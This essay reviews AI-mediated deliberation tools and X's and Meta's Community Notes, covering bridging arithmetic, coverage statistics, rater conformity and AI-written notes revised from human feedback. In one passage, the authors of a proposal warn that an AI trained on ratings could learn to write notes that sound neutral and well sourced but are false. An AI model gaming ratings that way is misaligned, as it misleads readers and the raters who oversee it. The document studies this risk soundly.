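Another criticism concerns what the agreement means. After using the Habermas Machine, groups moved about eight points closer to agreement, on a scale where 0 is an even split and 100 is unanimity. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions did not move. Flechtner objects that the shift could have come from people reasoning their way to common ground or from people accepting a cleverly chosen wording. The unmediated groups show that reading other opinions was not enough, but that fits either explanation. It would help if participants rated a list of considerations before and after, as members did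 in the citizens' assemblies that Flechtner studied.

Some critics think that agreement is the wrong target. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never made consensus the purpose of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues answer that common ground can include a clear account of what divides the group, such as a statement that members agree on one point and disagree on another. The software could produce such statements, but because it selects for endorsement, it will do so only when members prefer them.

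Tessler and colleagues raise the problem of scale. Their groups had at most five members, and a statement meant to please a thousand people might have almost no content. It would also be hard to check whether the model had invented any of the opinions in it. They suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then merging the statements ten at a time until one remains. People could inspect the text at every level. But an objection from one table would have to be kept through three rounds of writing, and if it has an 80% chance in each, it reaches the final statement only 51% of the time. They also suggest that AI critics, or a debate between AIs, could help people check the result.

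### AI systems that speak for people

Some newer designs use AI to stand in for participants. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that AI makes mediation faster but still requires people to read, write and come back, so it has AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This saves time, but a representative can raise the ambulance route only if the resident has mentioned it, and people often don't realise that something they know matters until they hear somebody get it wrong.

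*The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a tool that transcribes a live discussion and adds AI-written comments from the perspective of people who are absent. The comments helped make the missing viewpoints more concrete for participants. Because models narrow the range of arguments, the tool is probably better at reminding a group to consider absent people, such as market traders, than at supplying practical details about them, such as when they unload.

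### Following one point through a summary

The most direct test of whether summaries keep people's contributions is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the study in which summaries slightly under-represented unusual opinions. Its main dataset contains 3,000 opinions on ten questions. The model that scored the summaries was trained on ratings from another 4,500 people, who each wrote an opinion and rated how well a summary of other people's opinions represented it. So nobody asked the original contributors whether the summaries included their points.

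The study's results are a reason not to give that job to an ordinary chatbot. Ratings from the best general-purpose model tested, which is now old, had a correlation of only about 0.20 with human ratings, less than half that of the specially trained model. The study's current text reports that input order has no meaningful effect on the summaries, although *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study as evidence that it does. If the reported result holds, a late submission is at less of a disadvantage in an AI summary than on Polis.

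Zaghouani proposes an untested way to trace each point in a group statement to the contributions behind it. Software would split the statement into clauses and score how closely each resembles each contribution. Because a clause can resemble a contribution that didn't influence it, the software would also remove the likely sources and generate the clause again. If the clause changes or disappears, those contributions probably influenced it.

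In Zaghouani's invented example, 12 of 200 people in a consultation on city transport ask for better access for disabled passengers. The draft mentions "inclusive design", but its similarity to their comments is 0.52, below the proposed warning level of 0.7. One of the 12 objects that the draft omits their main request, wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The system offers three new wordings, and the participant picks one. Zaghouani estimates that a consultation with 5,000 participants would require about $80 of computing and four hours of a human facilitator's time.

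The removal test needs care when people repeat each other. If forty residents mention the ambulances, removing any one comment will change nothing, so the test would credit none of the residents unless the software removes all forty comments together. If the clause still appears, the model would probably have made the point without help. An organiser could use the same test on a debate, running the advocates with and without a human objection to see whether the objection adds anything.

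For a single objection, it is simpler to show the contributor the passage meant to contain it and ask whether it does. A resident who raised "the ambulance route to the hospital" will notice at once if the passage has changed it to "access concerns".

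## Selecting objections that opposing groups both accept

An open call can produce hundreds of objections, but a debate has room for only a few. Community Notes, whose contributors had written 1.6 million notes by January 2025, faces the same problem on a much larger scale.

The system began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Under an early rule, a note qualified if 84% of its ratings were "helpful", so it could qualify by attracting mostly raters who already agreed with it. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), written entirely by employees of Twitter (now X), describes the bridging formula that replaced this rule.

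### The rating formula

Raters call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The software predicts each rating from four terms:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint

The overall mean reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and leniency is how much more generous one rater is than the rest. Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers, and the last term raises the prediction when the rater's and note's viewpoints have the same sign and lowers it when the signs differ. The note's helpfulness is the approval that the other terms can't account for, and its status depends mainly on this number.

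Nobody tells the software who is left-wing or right-wing. It infers the viewpoints from the pattern of ratings, using matrix factorization. It starts with rough guesses for all the terms and adjusts them step by step to make this total as small as possible:

squared prediction errors + 0.15 × (squares of the mean, leniency and helpfulness terms) + 0.03 × (squares of the viewpoints)

The last two parts penalize large numbers, which stops a few ratings from having too much influence on the results. This matters because half the notes in the early data had four ratings or fewer. Wojcik and colleagues made the penalty on helpfulness five times as heavy as the one on viewpoints, so that the software would attribute approval to a shared viewpoint wherever it could.

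Suppose every rater so far has a viewpoint of +1 and calls a note helpful, and the overall mean and leniency are zero. The note's helpfulness and viewpoint must then add up to 1, but the ratings don't determine how to divide the 1 between them. If helpfulness is 1 and viewpoint is 0, the penalty is 0.15. The penalty is smallest, at 0.025, when helpfulness is 1/6 and viewpoint is 5/6. Unanimous approval from one side therefore gives the note a helpfulness of only about 0.17.

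### Why the more popular note can lose

Once both sides have rated a note, the ratings largely determine the division. Two notes illustrate this, again with the overall mean and leniency at zero, and with the penalties left out. Eight raters with a viewpoint of +1 call Note A helpful, and two with a viewpoint of −1 call it not helpful. Four raters on each side rate Note B, and three from each side call it helpful.

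| | Average at +1 | Average at −1 | Mean of all ratings | Helpfulness | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Note B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Note A's helpfulness and viewpoint values are both 0.50, because their sum must be 1 and their difference must be 0. Bridging selects Note B, even though Note A would win a vote.

In this simplified case, a note's helpfulness is the midpoint between the two sides' averages, however many raters each side has. If another 80 raters at +1 approved of Note A, its mean rating would rise to 0.98 and its helpfulness would stay at 0.50. (Polis's group-informed consensus multiplies the groups' approval rates instead, which is harsher on a note that one side rejects.)

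### From a score to Helpful status

In the 2022 version, the software labelled a note Helpful if its helpfulness score was at least 0.40 and Not Helpful if the score was −0.08 or below. Notes in between stayed at Needs More Ratings, and the public didn't see them.

These production scores are on a different scale from the example, so Note A's 0.50 would not necessarily pass. In production, the overall mean and the raters' leniency account for part of each rating, and the penalties shrink the rest. Wojcik and colleagues found that most notes were highly polarised, while those with the highest and lowest scores tended to have viewpoints near zero.

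The software fits the formula twice. After the first round, it checks each rater's early ratings against the provisional results and drops raters who matched them less than 66% of the time. It also drops people whose own notes have done badly. These filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings before the second round.

X has since added many rules. Its published guide, Community Notes (2025), describes separate versions of the model for regions where the system is new and for particular topics. Another rule gives a note Not Helpful status if raters on both sides mostly dislike it. According to a later revision of the guide, a note that qualifies waits at least 30 minutes for more ratings, and up to 180 minutes if another model predicts it will lose its status.

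A debate organiser could copy the arithmetic more easily than collect enough ratings. Even with about 160,000 ratings, Wojcik and colleagues had to leave out more than half the notes, mainly because many had fewer than five ratings each. Forty people discussing one high street will not have rated enough earlier objections to reveal their viewpoints. The organiser could instead ask them whether they favour the closure, average each side's ratings and take the midpoint of the two averages, as in the example.

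Asking directly also lets the organiser choose the relevant divide. The Birdwatch formula gives each person a single viewpoint number, because adding a second hardly improved its predictions. On a national platform, that number will mostly reflect party politics. In the high street dispute, left-wing and right-wing shoppers might both dismiss an objection that every market trader considers decisive, and a formula that accounted only for party differences would count the shoppers' agreement as consensus.

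### Does bridging choose better notes than a vote?

Wojcik and colleagues tested their formula on Twitter users who were not contributors, showing some a potentially misleading tweet alone and others the tweet with a note. In a December 2021 survey of 7,387 people, those who saw notes chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree with the tweet than those who saw no note. Those who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree. Democrats rated the bridging notes about three percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by other methods, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful.

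The 41% is probably too high, because Wojcik and colleagues used the same survey to choose among several algorithms, and the one that does best in such a comparison usually does so partly by luck. A second survey of 15,935 people, with new notes, found a reduction of 26%. That survey also included notes that scored slightly too low for Helpful status, which may partly explain the smaller reduction. It did not retest the 84% rule, so the size of bridging's advantage is uncertain. The advantage among Republicans is still a good sign, since the formula is meant to find notes that appeal beyond their authors' own side.

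These surveys measured whether people stopped agreeing with a tweet that contributors had called misleading. They are weaker evidence that the notes were true, because a persuasive false note would lower agreement too.

### Most notes never get a verdict

The drawback of bridging is that it selects very few notes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) examined every note from the first four years. Of these, 87.7% were still at Needs More Ratings and 8.3% had reached Helpful status. Contributors had proposed notes on about a million posts, but only 13.55% of those posts ever received a Helpful one. Notes that reached Helpful status took 26 hours on average to do so.

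*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that raters reached a verdict, favourable or not, on 11.5% of Community Notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share rated Helpful has broadly declined since May 2024. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of notes that had once qualified for display later disappeared, especially those on high-stakes topics.

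Some hidden notes would not have helped readers. Donald Trump's post of his police mugshot in August 2023 attracted 90 notes, the most of any post, and none reached Helpful status. Few readers would have wanted to see all 90. Among English notes, the second-largest general category that Mohammadi and colleagues found consists largely of notes about other notes, many of which argue that the post needs no correction. A selection rule should leave out most of these.

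But accurate notes can fail too. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election never appeared to users. The bridging formula uses only the ratings, so it cannot distinguish a correct note that one side approves of and the other rejects from a partisan attack with the same ratings.

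*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* suggests that a note may stay at Needs More Ratings either because it never gets five ratings or because it never gets approval from a wide enough range of viewpoints. More raters would help a note that few people have seen, but as Note A shows, they don't help a note that one side keeps rejecting. An organiser should therefore record how many people on each side rated an objection, along with its score.

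### False claims before the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 tested the system on a subject where agreement is hardest to reach. NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, collected posts on X that made false claims about the elections. Only 13 of the posts carried a note, according to *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), an AFP news agency report published by eNCA. One false claim was that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. Elon Musk, who owns X, made at least four of the false claims, and none of those four had a note. X did not respond to AFP.

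NewsGuard put the failure rate at 93.1%. Its statement describes this as a share of false claims, while IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) describes it as a share of sampled posts. The count of 13 suggests that it is a share of posts, which would make the sample about 190. The figure covers every way a correction can fail, without separating cases where nobody proposed a note from cases where raters split over one, so bridging may be responsible for only part of it.

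Meta has used a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads since it ended professional fact-checking in the United States in 2025. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that Meta published in the month before the midterms. About a quarter (1,669) were about American politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta's fact-checkers had not been allowed to flag. Many others were not fact checks and gave unnecessary context or opinions, so agreement across groups does not guarantee a useful objection.

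Meta told Mantzarlis that it publishes an average of 240 notes a day but declined to comment on its plans for sharing data. Its public feed contains only successful notes, so outsiders can't calculate how many fail, though they can for X.

In September 2026, Indicator, the publication Mantzarlis writes for, measured coverage among posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a corrective note, compared with 20.5% on X. The posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as its American fact-checking programme did, and that its system is newer than X's and needs time.

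Both sides can be right, because volunteers and professionals choose different posts. Contributors may be writing many notes while ignoring the claims that AFP considers important. Similarly, people objecting to a debate could focus on one weak example and ignore an advocate's main claim. An organiser can prevent this by listing the main claims and asking for objections to each.

Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, compares Meta's totals with fact-checking in Europe. Meta reported more than 1.4 million American contributors and 50,000 notes after about a year and a half. In the European Union, it applied fact-checking labels to about 49 million pieces of content in 2025. The gap is smaller than it looks because software copies a fact-checker's label onto duplicates of the same post. Mündges writes that every copy of a post needs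 its own note, but Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, describes a way to extend a note to nearly identical posts in the same app if enough contributors agree.

Mündges also argues that bridging gives partisans a veto over accurate notes they dislike. Meta presents the same rule as a protection against bias, since no majority can publish a note without support from people who usually disagree with it. The rule has both effects, and the case for it is strongest where trust matters most. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes Community Notes as a way to reach people who would dismiss an official correction, but concedes that consensus has limits.

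### Raters who learn to agree

Bridging only works if people who disagree with a note say so, but X gives them a reason not to. Since September 2022, contributors have gained points when their ratings match a note's final status and lost points when they don't. New contributors need enough points before they can write notes. Someone who knows an unusual fact may therefore have to spend a while matching other people's ratings before sharing it.

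*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes in raters' behaviour after X introduced this rule. The share of raters on the smaller side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the rule, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note suited their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

Results also differed by topic. Before the change, the first note on a post became Helpful about 6% of the time on both controversial and uncontroversial topics. Afterwards, the rate was 12.6% on controversial topics and 19.9% on uncontroversial ones. Both rates rose partly because X relaxed its definition of helpfulness at about the same time. Raters with minority viewpoints also moved away from controversial notes more than other raters did.

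Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as people adjusting their ratings to the result they expect, but they accept that the comparison by topic does not identify a cause. A weaker link between viewpoint and ratings could also mean that raters had become less partisan, which would be an improvement. It is harder to explain the fall in minority raters' activity on controversial notes by reduced partisanship.

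Their proposed remedy is to judge raters by how consistent they are. The software would fit the usual formula, measure how far each person's ratings fall from its predictions, and weight each rater by

weight = 1 / (average squared prediction error)

A rater whose ratings are typically 0.2 away from the prediction would count four times as much as one whose ratings are typically 0.4 away. The predictions account for viewpoint, so a person who regularly disagrees with the majority keeps full influence as long as the disagreement follows a pattern. On data from X, this weighting lowered the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%.

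The change would remove a reason to conform, but it would help a rare objection only somewhat, because a note would still need approval from both sides. Someone who rejects every note on a subject is also consistent, whether right or wrong. A resident who joins only to report the ambulance route has no record to judge.

### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents another method, designed to protect knowledge that only a minority has. People give their own answer and predict what share of other people will give each answer. The method then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

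Take the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous. Suppose that 60 of 100 people say yes and expect 85% of people to agree with them. The other 40 say no, but they know that the mistake is common and expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is

0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 70% = 79% yes

Only 60% said "yes", fewer than predicted. "No" received 40%, more than the predicted 21%, so the method correctly selects "no" even though it lost the vote.

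The method works here because the informed people understand the mistake the others are making. Those who say yes don't realize they are missing something, so they overestimate how many people will agree with them.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions, and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by people's confidence. The gain is useful but limited. If a majority vote got 30 of 100 questions wrong, the same reduction would leave about 24 wrong.

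In principle, even a tiny minority's answer can win, but with numbers this small, a couple of careless answers can decide the result. Suppose an organiser asks 100 residents whether the high street is the ambulance route. Five say yes and expect 20% of people to say yes, while 95 say no and expect 3% to say yes. The average prediction is 3.85%, less than the actual 5%, so the method selects "yes". If two of the five had instead said no and predicted 3%, "yes" would have had 3% against an average prediction of about 3.5%, and the method would have selected "no".

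A false belief can win in the same way. Suppose an election was honest, but 10% of people believe officials altered the vote count, and they expect 40% of people to agree with them. If everyone else expects only 5% to believe it, the average prediction is 8.5%. The actual figure of 10% is higher, so the false belief is surprisingly popular. The method's guarantee depends on people sharing a rough understanding of how others would answer if each possibility were true, and groups that get their news from different places may not share that understanding.

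The method also needs a question with a correct answer, and someone has to raise the objection before an organiser can ask about it, so it is better for checking a disputed fact than for finding a missing one.

X uses a related idea to block notes. Its guide to Community Notes describes a check for notes that get more "Incorrect" ratings than the software would expect from the people rating them. Such a note needs a higher score to earn Helpful status, and a strong enough signal blocks it completely. X estimates the expected ratings from past behaviour instead of asking people to predict them. The check may stop a popular note that is wrong, but it doesn't help a correct note that one side rejects.

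### Rare knowledge and broad agreement

Bridging works for some objections that few people know about. On Polis, a pass from someone who doesn't know the answer lowers a statement's score, but the Community Notes formula uses only the ratings people submit, so those who don't rate a note because they don't know the answer don't count against it. If the resident's objection links to a map of emergency routes, people on both sides can check it in a minute and approve it, even if none of them knew about the route.

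Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which including a source made a note 2.33 times as likely to reach Helpful status, although sources that seemed politically biased lowered its chances. Meta requires a link in every note. That rule would be too strict for a local debate, because a resident who has seen the ambulances pass every day may have nothing to link to. The organiser could check the resident's claim better by phoning the ambulance service than by counting votes.

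Bridging works badly for objections about interests. Shoppers who want a street without cars may see the market trader's complaint about unloading as an obstacle and rate it unhelpful, but their rating is weak evidence of whether the trader would be worse off. An organiser might do better to ask whether a reader should know about the problem before deciding, since people who disagree with the trader could still say yes. None of these studies tested such a question.

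When an objection points out a flaw in an advocate's reasoning, approval from both sides is more informative than rejection. If people who favour a road closure accept that their own advocate has ignored displaced traffic, the reader has good reason to take the objection seriously. If they reject it, they may have found a mistake in the objection or may be defending their side, and the scores alone don't show which.

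A debate can also set a lower threshold for showing objections than a social network sets for notes. Wojcik and colleagues set a high threshold because they considered showing a poor note worse than missing a good one. A published note appears under a post as the platform's only correction, and a false one may go unanswered. In an AI-generated debate, the opposing advocate can answer an objection immediately, so a weak objection does less harm. An organiser with room for three objections could show the one with the best bridging score, plus the strongest one-sided objection from each camp, and tell the reader which groups accepted each.

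## What happens when people correct AI-written notes

AI systems have been writing Community Notes on X alongside people since September 2025. In June 2026, a single system run by X wrote more than half of the notes shown to the public. People still rate every note, and they can also tell the AI what to change on some of them. This makes X the largest live test of what happens when people object to AI-written text.

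### Who writes and who rates

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed that people and AI systems both write notes, that all notes enter the same pool, and that only people rate them. The team, which included three X employees, argued that the public trusts Community Notes because of who judges the notes, so it matters less who drafts them. AI could search and summarise quickly, while people would cover breaking news and specialist subjects and notice how readers were likely to understand a post.

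Li and colleagues also saw risks in this approach. An AI that learns to earn good ratings might write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are false. People might lose interest in writing notes if AI does it faster. AI notes might converge on a bland, inoffensive style, and volunteers might not have time to rate them all.

Li and colleagues recommended training AI on the ratings anyway. A model would predict how raters with different viewpoints would respond to a draft, and training would reward the AI for a high expected helpfulness score. They warned that rewarding the score alone would quickly make the notes bland, so they suggested rewarding new approaches too.

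They also suggested a small AI-generated debate for raters, in which one AI attacks a proposed note and checks its sources while another defends it. This might expose a persuasive error, but it would help less if neither AI knows the relevant fact.

### How an AI note writer earns its quota

An AI note writer is an automated account that proposes notes for human raters to judge. Members of the public can build one, but it has to pass a test first. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who all work on the system at X, describe the test in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. At least 95% of the account's 50 most recent trial notes need working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. Another model scores whether each note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of these notes must score above the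 20th percentile of past Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

Few accounts failed on quality. Of the 65 that began the test, 5 failed the check on claims and opinion, 13 never submitted 50 notes, and 15 passed but published nothing. The other 32 accounts published notes, and 19 of these accounts were still active in June 2026.

After that, human ratings determine how much an account can write. X calculates

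hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes counted

over the account's recent notes. The 14-day version leaves out notes that have neither a verdict nor ten ratings. The daily limit rises steeply with the hit rate:

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 3% | 9 |
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Human notes average a hit rate of 1.4% on this basis, because 10.4% are rated Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful. An AI account with that record could submit about five notes a day. X therefore lets an AI account write many notes only if raters like them much better than the average person's.

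AI writers choose which posts to write notes on from feeds X compiles of posts that users have questioned. A post can enter a feed because someone requested a note on it or asked Grok, X's AI model, whether it was true. The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day and the largest about 24,000, and accounts need a good record to use the larger ones.

### X's own writer

X's system, the Community Writer, uses the same public interface and follows the same quota rules as other AI accounts. It works in four steps:

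1. A model predicts which posts are likely to get a Helpful note. In the larger feeds, the writer skips the least promising ones.
2. Two versions of Grok research the post and draft notes. X trained one of them on what raters had found helpful before, and it also receives sources that users suggested when they requested a note.
3. Further models, called rejectors, discard drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. One compares each draft with 100 recent Helpful notes and 100 that raters turned down.
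4. Once a note has three ratings, another model checks every minute whether it still has a good chance, and deletes it if not. This model sees the ratings divided by the raters' viewpoints, so it can tell a partisan split from general dislike.

Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the Community Writer proposed 41% of all notes and wrote 52% of the Helpful ones, while using 22% of the ratings. Early deletion helps explain why it used so few ratings. It also leaves some human objections out of the statistics, because a note deleted after a few bad ratings never receives Not Helpful status.

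### Posts that only people or only AI corrected

Among posts with a Helpful note that June, 42% had notes proposed only by AI, 30% only by people and 28% by both. Miller and colleagues see this as evidence that AI adds to what people do. They assume that where only AI proposed a note, contributors saw it, thought it was good enough and didn't write another.

Some of those contributors would presumably have written a note if the AI had not. On posts where the Community Writer and somebody else both proposed notes, the Community Writer proposed its note first 60% of the time. The totals also suggest that AI notes displaced some human ones. Daily Helpful notes rose by 86.0% in the year after AI accounts joined. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of them at the end of that year, everyone else produced 0.48 × 1.86 = 0.89 times the earlier total, a fall of about 11%. The human total would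 be lower still, because "everyone else" includes other AI accounts. This estimate combines figures from different months, and people may have written fewer successful notes for other reasons.

The 30% is also weaker evidence of human insight than it looks. Even the largest feed contained only 73.4% of the posts on which people wrote Helpful notes, and the Community Writer's filter reduced that to 55.8%. On many of the remaining posts, the AI may not have tried to write a note, so the lack of one doesn't show that it missed something people saw.

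In all, 41% of posts with a Helpful note had no Helpful note from AI. Subtracting the 30% where AI proposed nothing leaves 11% where AI proposed a note but only a person's was rated Helpful. The 11% is more informative because on those posts a human writer provided something that raters wanted and the AI's note lacked, although it may have been better wording instead of a new fact. To find out which, someone would have to compare the notes' arguments, as Kim and colleagues did with essays in *Argument Collapse*.

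### Are AI notes better than human ones?

Comparisons of AI and human notes seem to contradict each other. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares all AI notes with all human notes over seven months. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), a University of Washington study by De, Slaughter and colleagues, makes the same comparison over a later period.

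| Work | Period | Which notes | AI notes Helpful | Human notes Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | One AI writer and people on the same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| R Street Institute | Sept 2025 – March 2026 | 24 AI accounts and all people | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | Feb – May 2026 | All AI accounts and all people | 14.1% | 9.0% |

The last column explains much of the contradiction. People succeeded 18.0% of the time on the posts Li and Bakker's writer had chosen, about twice their rate across X. AI accounts work from posts that users have already questioned, where any note has a better chance. People can write about any post, including ones that hardly anyone will see. They also write notes arguing that a post is not misleading, which AI accounts can't do. The choice of posts could therefore account for a large part of the AI advantage in the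 other two comparisons.

Li and Bakker's figures have the opposite problem. Their AI writer had to wait until users had flagged a post, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes received 22, and the rating formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

To remove this difference, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. When one person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time. In the remaining cases, they rated the AI note higher 54.4% of the time. So people seem to like AI notes slightly more than human ones when the same raters judge both on the same post.

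R Street counts only notes that got a verdict, and finds success rates of 88.8% for AI and 68.5% for people. The same measure gives 92% and 81% for Li and Bakker's notes. That gap is about half as large, which again suggests that the choice of posts matters but doesn't explain the whole difference between AI and people.

The advantage also depends on who is rating. In Li and Bakker's main model, with ratings from 0 to 1 and a rater's viewpoint *v* running from negative (left) to positive (right), the extra approval for an AI note is

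0.104 − 0.087*v* − 0.190*v*²

That is about 0.10 for a rater in the centre or moderately to the left (*v* = −0.5), but only 0.01 at *v* = 0.5. Slightly further to the right, the equation predicts that raters prefer human notes. An AI that readers approve of on average can still do badly with one group of them.

None of these comparisons checked whether the notes were true. Li and Bakker found that AI notes cited more reliable news sources, but among raters who found fault with a note, about the same share marked it incorrect whether AI (24.0%) or a person (22.6%) had written it.

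### Correct, but not needed

The most common complaint about AI notes is that the post didn't need one. Li and Bakker found that 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes included the label "note not needed", compared with 25.7% for human notes on the same posts. Their AI writer tended to take jokes, satire and opinions literally, even though it skipped 29% of the posts it was offered because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone.

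R Street describes similar cases. One AI note correctly identified the origin of a character in a meme, but the post was a joke that made no claim about it. Another accurately reported that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, although the post was about what had been said there.

This human feedback is useful, and a fact-checking model would struggle to produce it because every statement in the note is correct. An AI advocate could make the same mistake by using a turn on a claim that nobody meant seriously. Contributors to a debate should therefore be able to object that a point is irrelevant, as well as that it is wrong.

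Raters also stop plain errors. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that one AI note dated an event in September 2025 to "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", and raters kept it from the public. They never approved another AI note, which claimed that MSNBC's video of an October 2025 protest in Boston was from 2017. But contributors could see the draft, screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post that has since disappeared. The account that wrote the note later admitted the mistake. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that this account was the most prolific note writer that autumn.

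### Telling the AI what to change

Ratings can block a bad note but can't correct it. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which an AI model drafts and then revises in response to contributors' suggestions. Grok writes the first version when an experienced note writer flags a post. Contributors rate it and can explain in their own words what is wrong. The system replaces a version more readily if raters have rejected it than if they have approved it. It notifies contributors whether it used their suggestions, and locks the note's status after two weeks without changes.

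De and colleagues studied the whole collection up to 5 May 2026, which contained 19,146 note versions on 10,600 posts and 211,850 ratings and suggestions. They used GPT-5.5 to sort about 10,500 written suggestions by type. Grok then judged whether the next version had used each suggestion, following instructions that X had published. The last column below shows how much a note's helpfulness score rose when a new version used at least one suggestion of each type, adjusted for the earlier score, the number of suggestions and the other types used.

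| Type of suggestion | Share of suggestions | How often adopted | Associated rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges a claim | 40.1% | Often | 0.085 |
| Comments on policy, such as "Note not needed" | 21.4% | Rarely | 0.086 |
| Adds or requests context | 15.7% | Often | Not significant |
| Criticises a source | 7.3% | 37.7% | Not significant |
| Expresses a personal or moral opinion | 6.7% | 1.2% | Too few to estimate |
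| Objects to AI-written notes | 4.8% | 4% | Too few to estimate |
| Asks for changes to wording or layout | 4.1% | 31.3% | 0.081 |

Many of the suggestions are the kind a debate organiser would want. One contributor wrote that a video of people dancing on a train was from October 2024, not 2026, and named the person who made it. Another pointed out that none of the note's sources showed the picture in question. A third asked for an explanation of the difference between net worth and cash, because the post seemed to confuse them.

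Nearly half of the suggestions (48.8%) contained nothing that anyone could verify. Such suggestions can still be useful, as when someone asks for more neutral language or objects that a joke needs no correction. A better measure of waste is the roughly 27% of suggestions that gave the AI nothing it could use to edit the note, such as "Hes distracting from the Epstein files."

### Did the suggestions make the notes better?

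The latest versions of the notes scored higher than the first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. Suggestions that challenged a claim predicted a 0.085 rise in score, which is substantial given that the original threshold for Helpful status was 0.40.

The evidence for this figure is weaker than the size of the collection suggests. It comes from the 285 revisions that used at least one suggestion and had scores before and after. Nobody assigned suggestions at random, and one revision can change several things at once. Most people who rated a second version had not rated the first, so part of any change in score may come from different raters. The link between long chains and improvement is also hard to interpret, because X replaces rejected drafts most readily and a note that starts with a low score has more room to rise.

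Policy comments predicted as large an improvement as factual challenges did, although Grok seldom adopted them. Perhaps the few it adopted were unusually good. Grok may also give too little weight to objections about whether a correction is needed, which would fit the complaints about unnecessary notes.

Once the researchers accounted for a suggestion's type, neither including a link nor the contributor's long experience on the platform made a clear difference to its effect. Suggestions from people who had rated many notes predicted slightly larger gains (0.037), and those from people with extreme viewpoints predicted slightly smaller ones (−0.034). An organiser would have little reason to turn newcomers away, although the contributors were mostly veterans and 83.3% had already earned the right to write their own notes.

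### Why so few Collaborative Notes reach the public

Only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The gap is too large to be explained by X storing each version as a separate note, which could lower the rate when a post has several drafts and only one succeeds. Posts had 1.8 versions on average, so even if the 1.8% figure counts every version, at most about 3.3% of posts got a Helpful Collaborative Note.

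Few people rated the Collaborative Notes. The median one had 5 raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for ordinary AI notes and 23 for human ones. According to Miller and colleagues, a note effectively needs 10 ratings to become Helpful, so more than half of the Collaborative Notes had almost no chance of becoming Helpful, however good the text was.

Revision makes the shortage worse, because each new version needs new ratings. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back for the second, and 21.7% were still rating by the fifth. If 20 people rate the first draft, about eight will rate the next one, so others have to join them to provide enough ratings. De and colleagues suspect that some contributors dislike working on AI notes and that being asked for written suggestions discourages others.

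They propose carrying ratings forward from one version of a note to the next. The software could measure how much a revision changed the opinions of people who rated both versions, then adjust the ratings of people who saw only the first. Notifications could also bring earlier raters back. An organiser of an AI-generated debate can avoid most of the problem by keeping each objection as a separate item next to the advocate's text, so that revising the speech doesn't erase the judgements people have already made about the objection.

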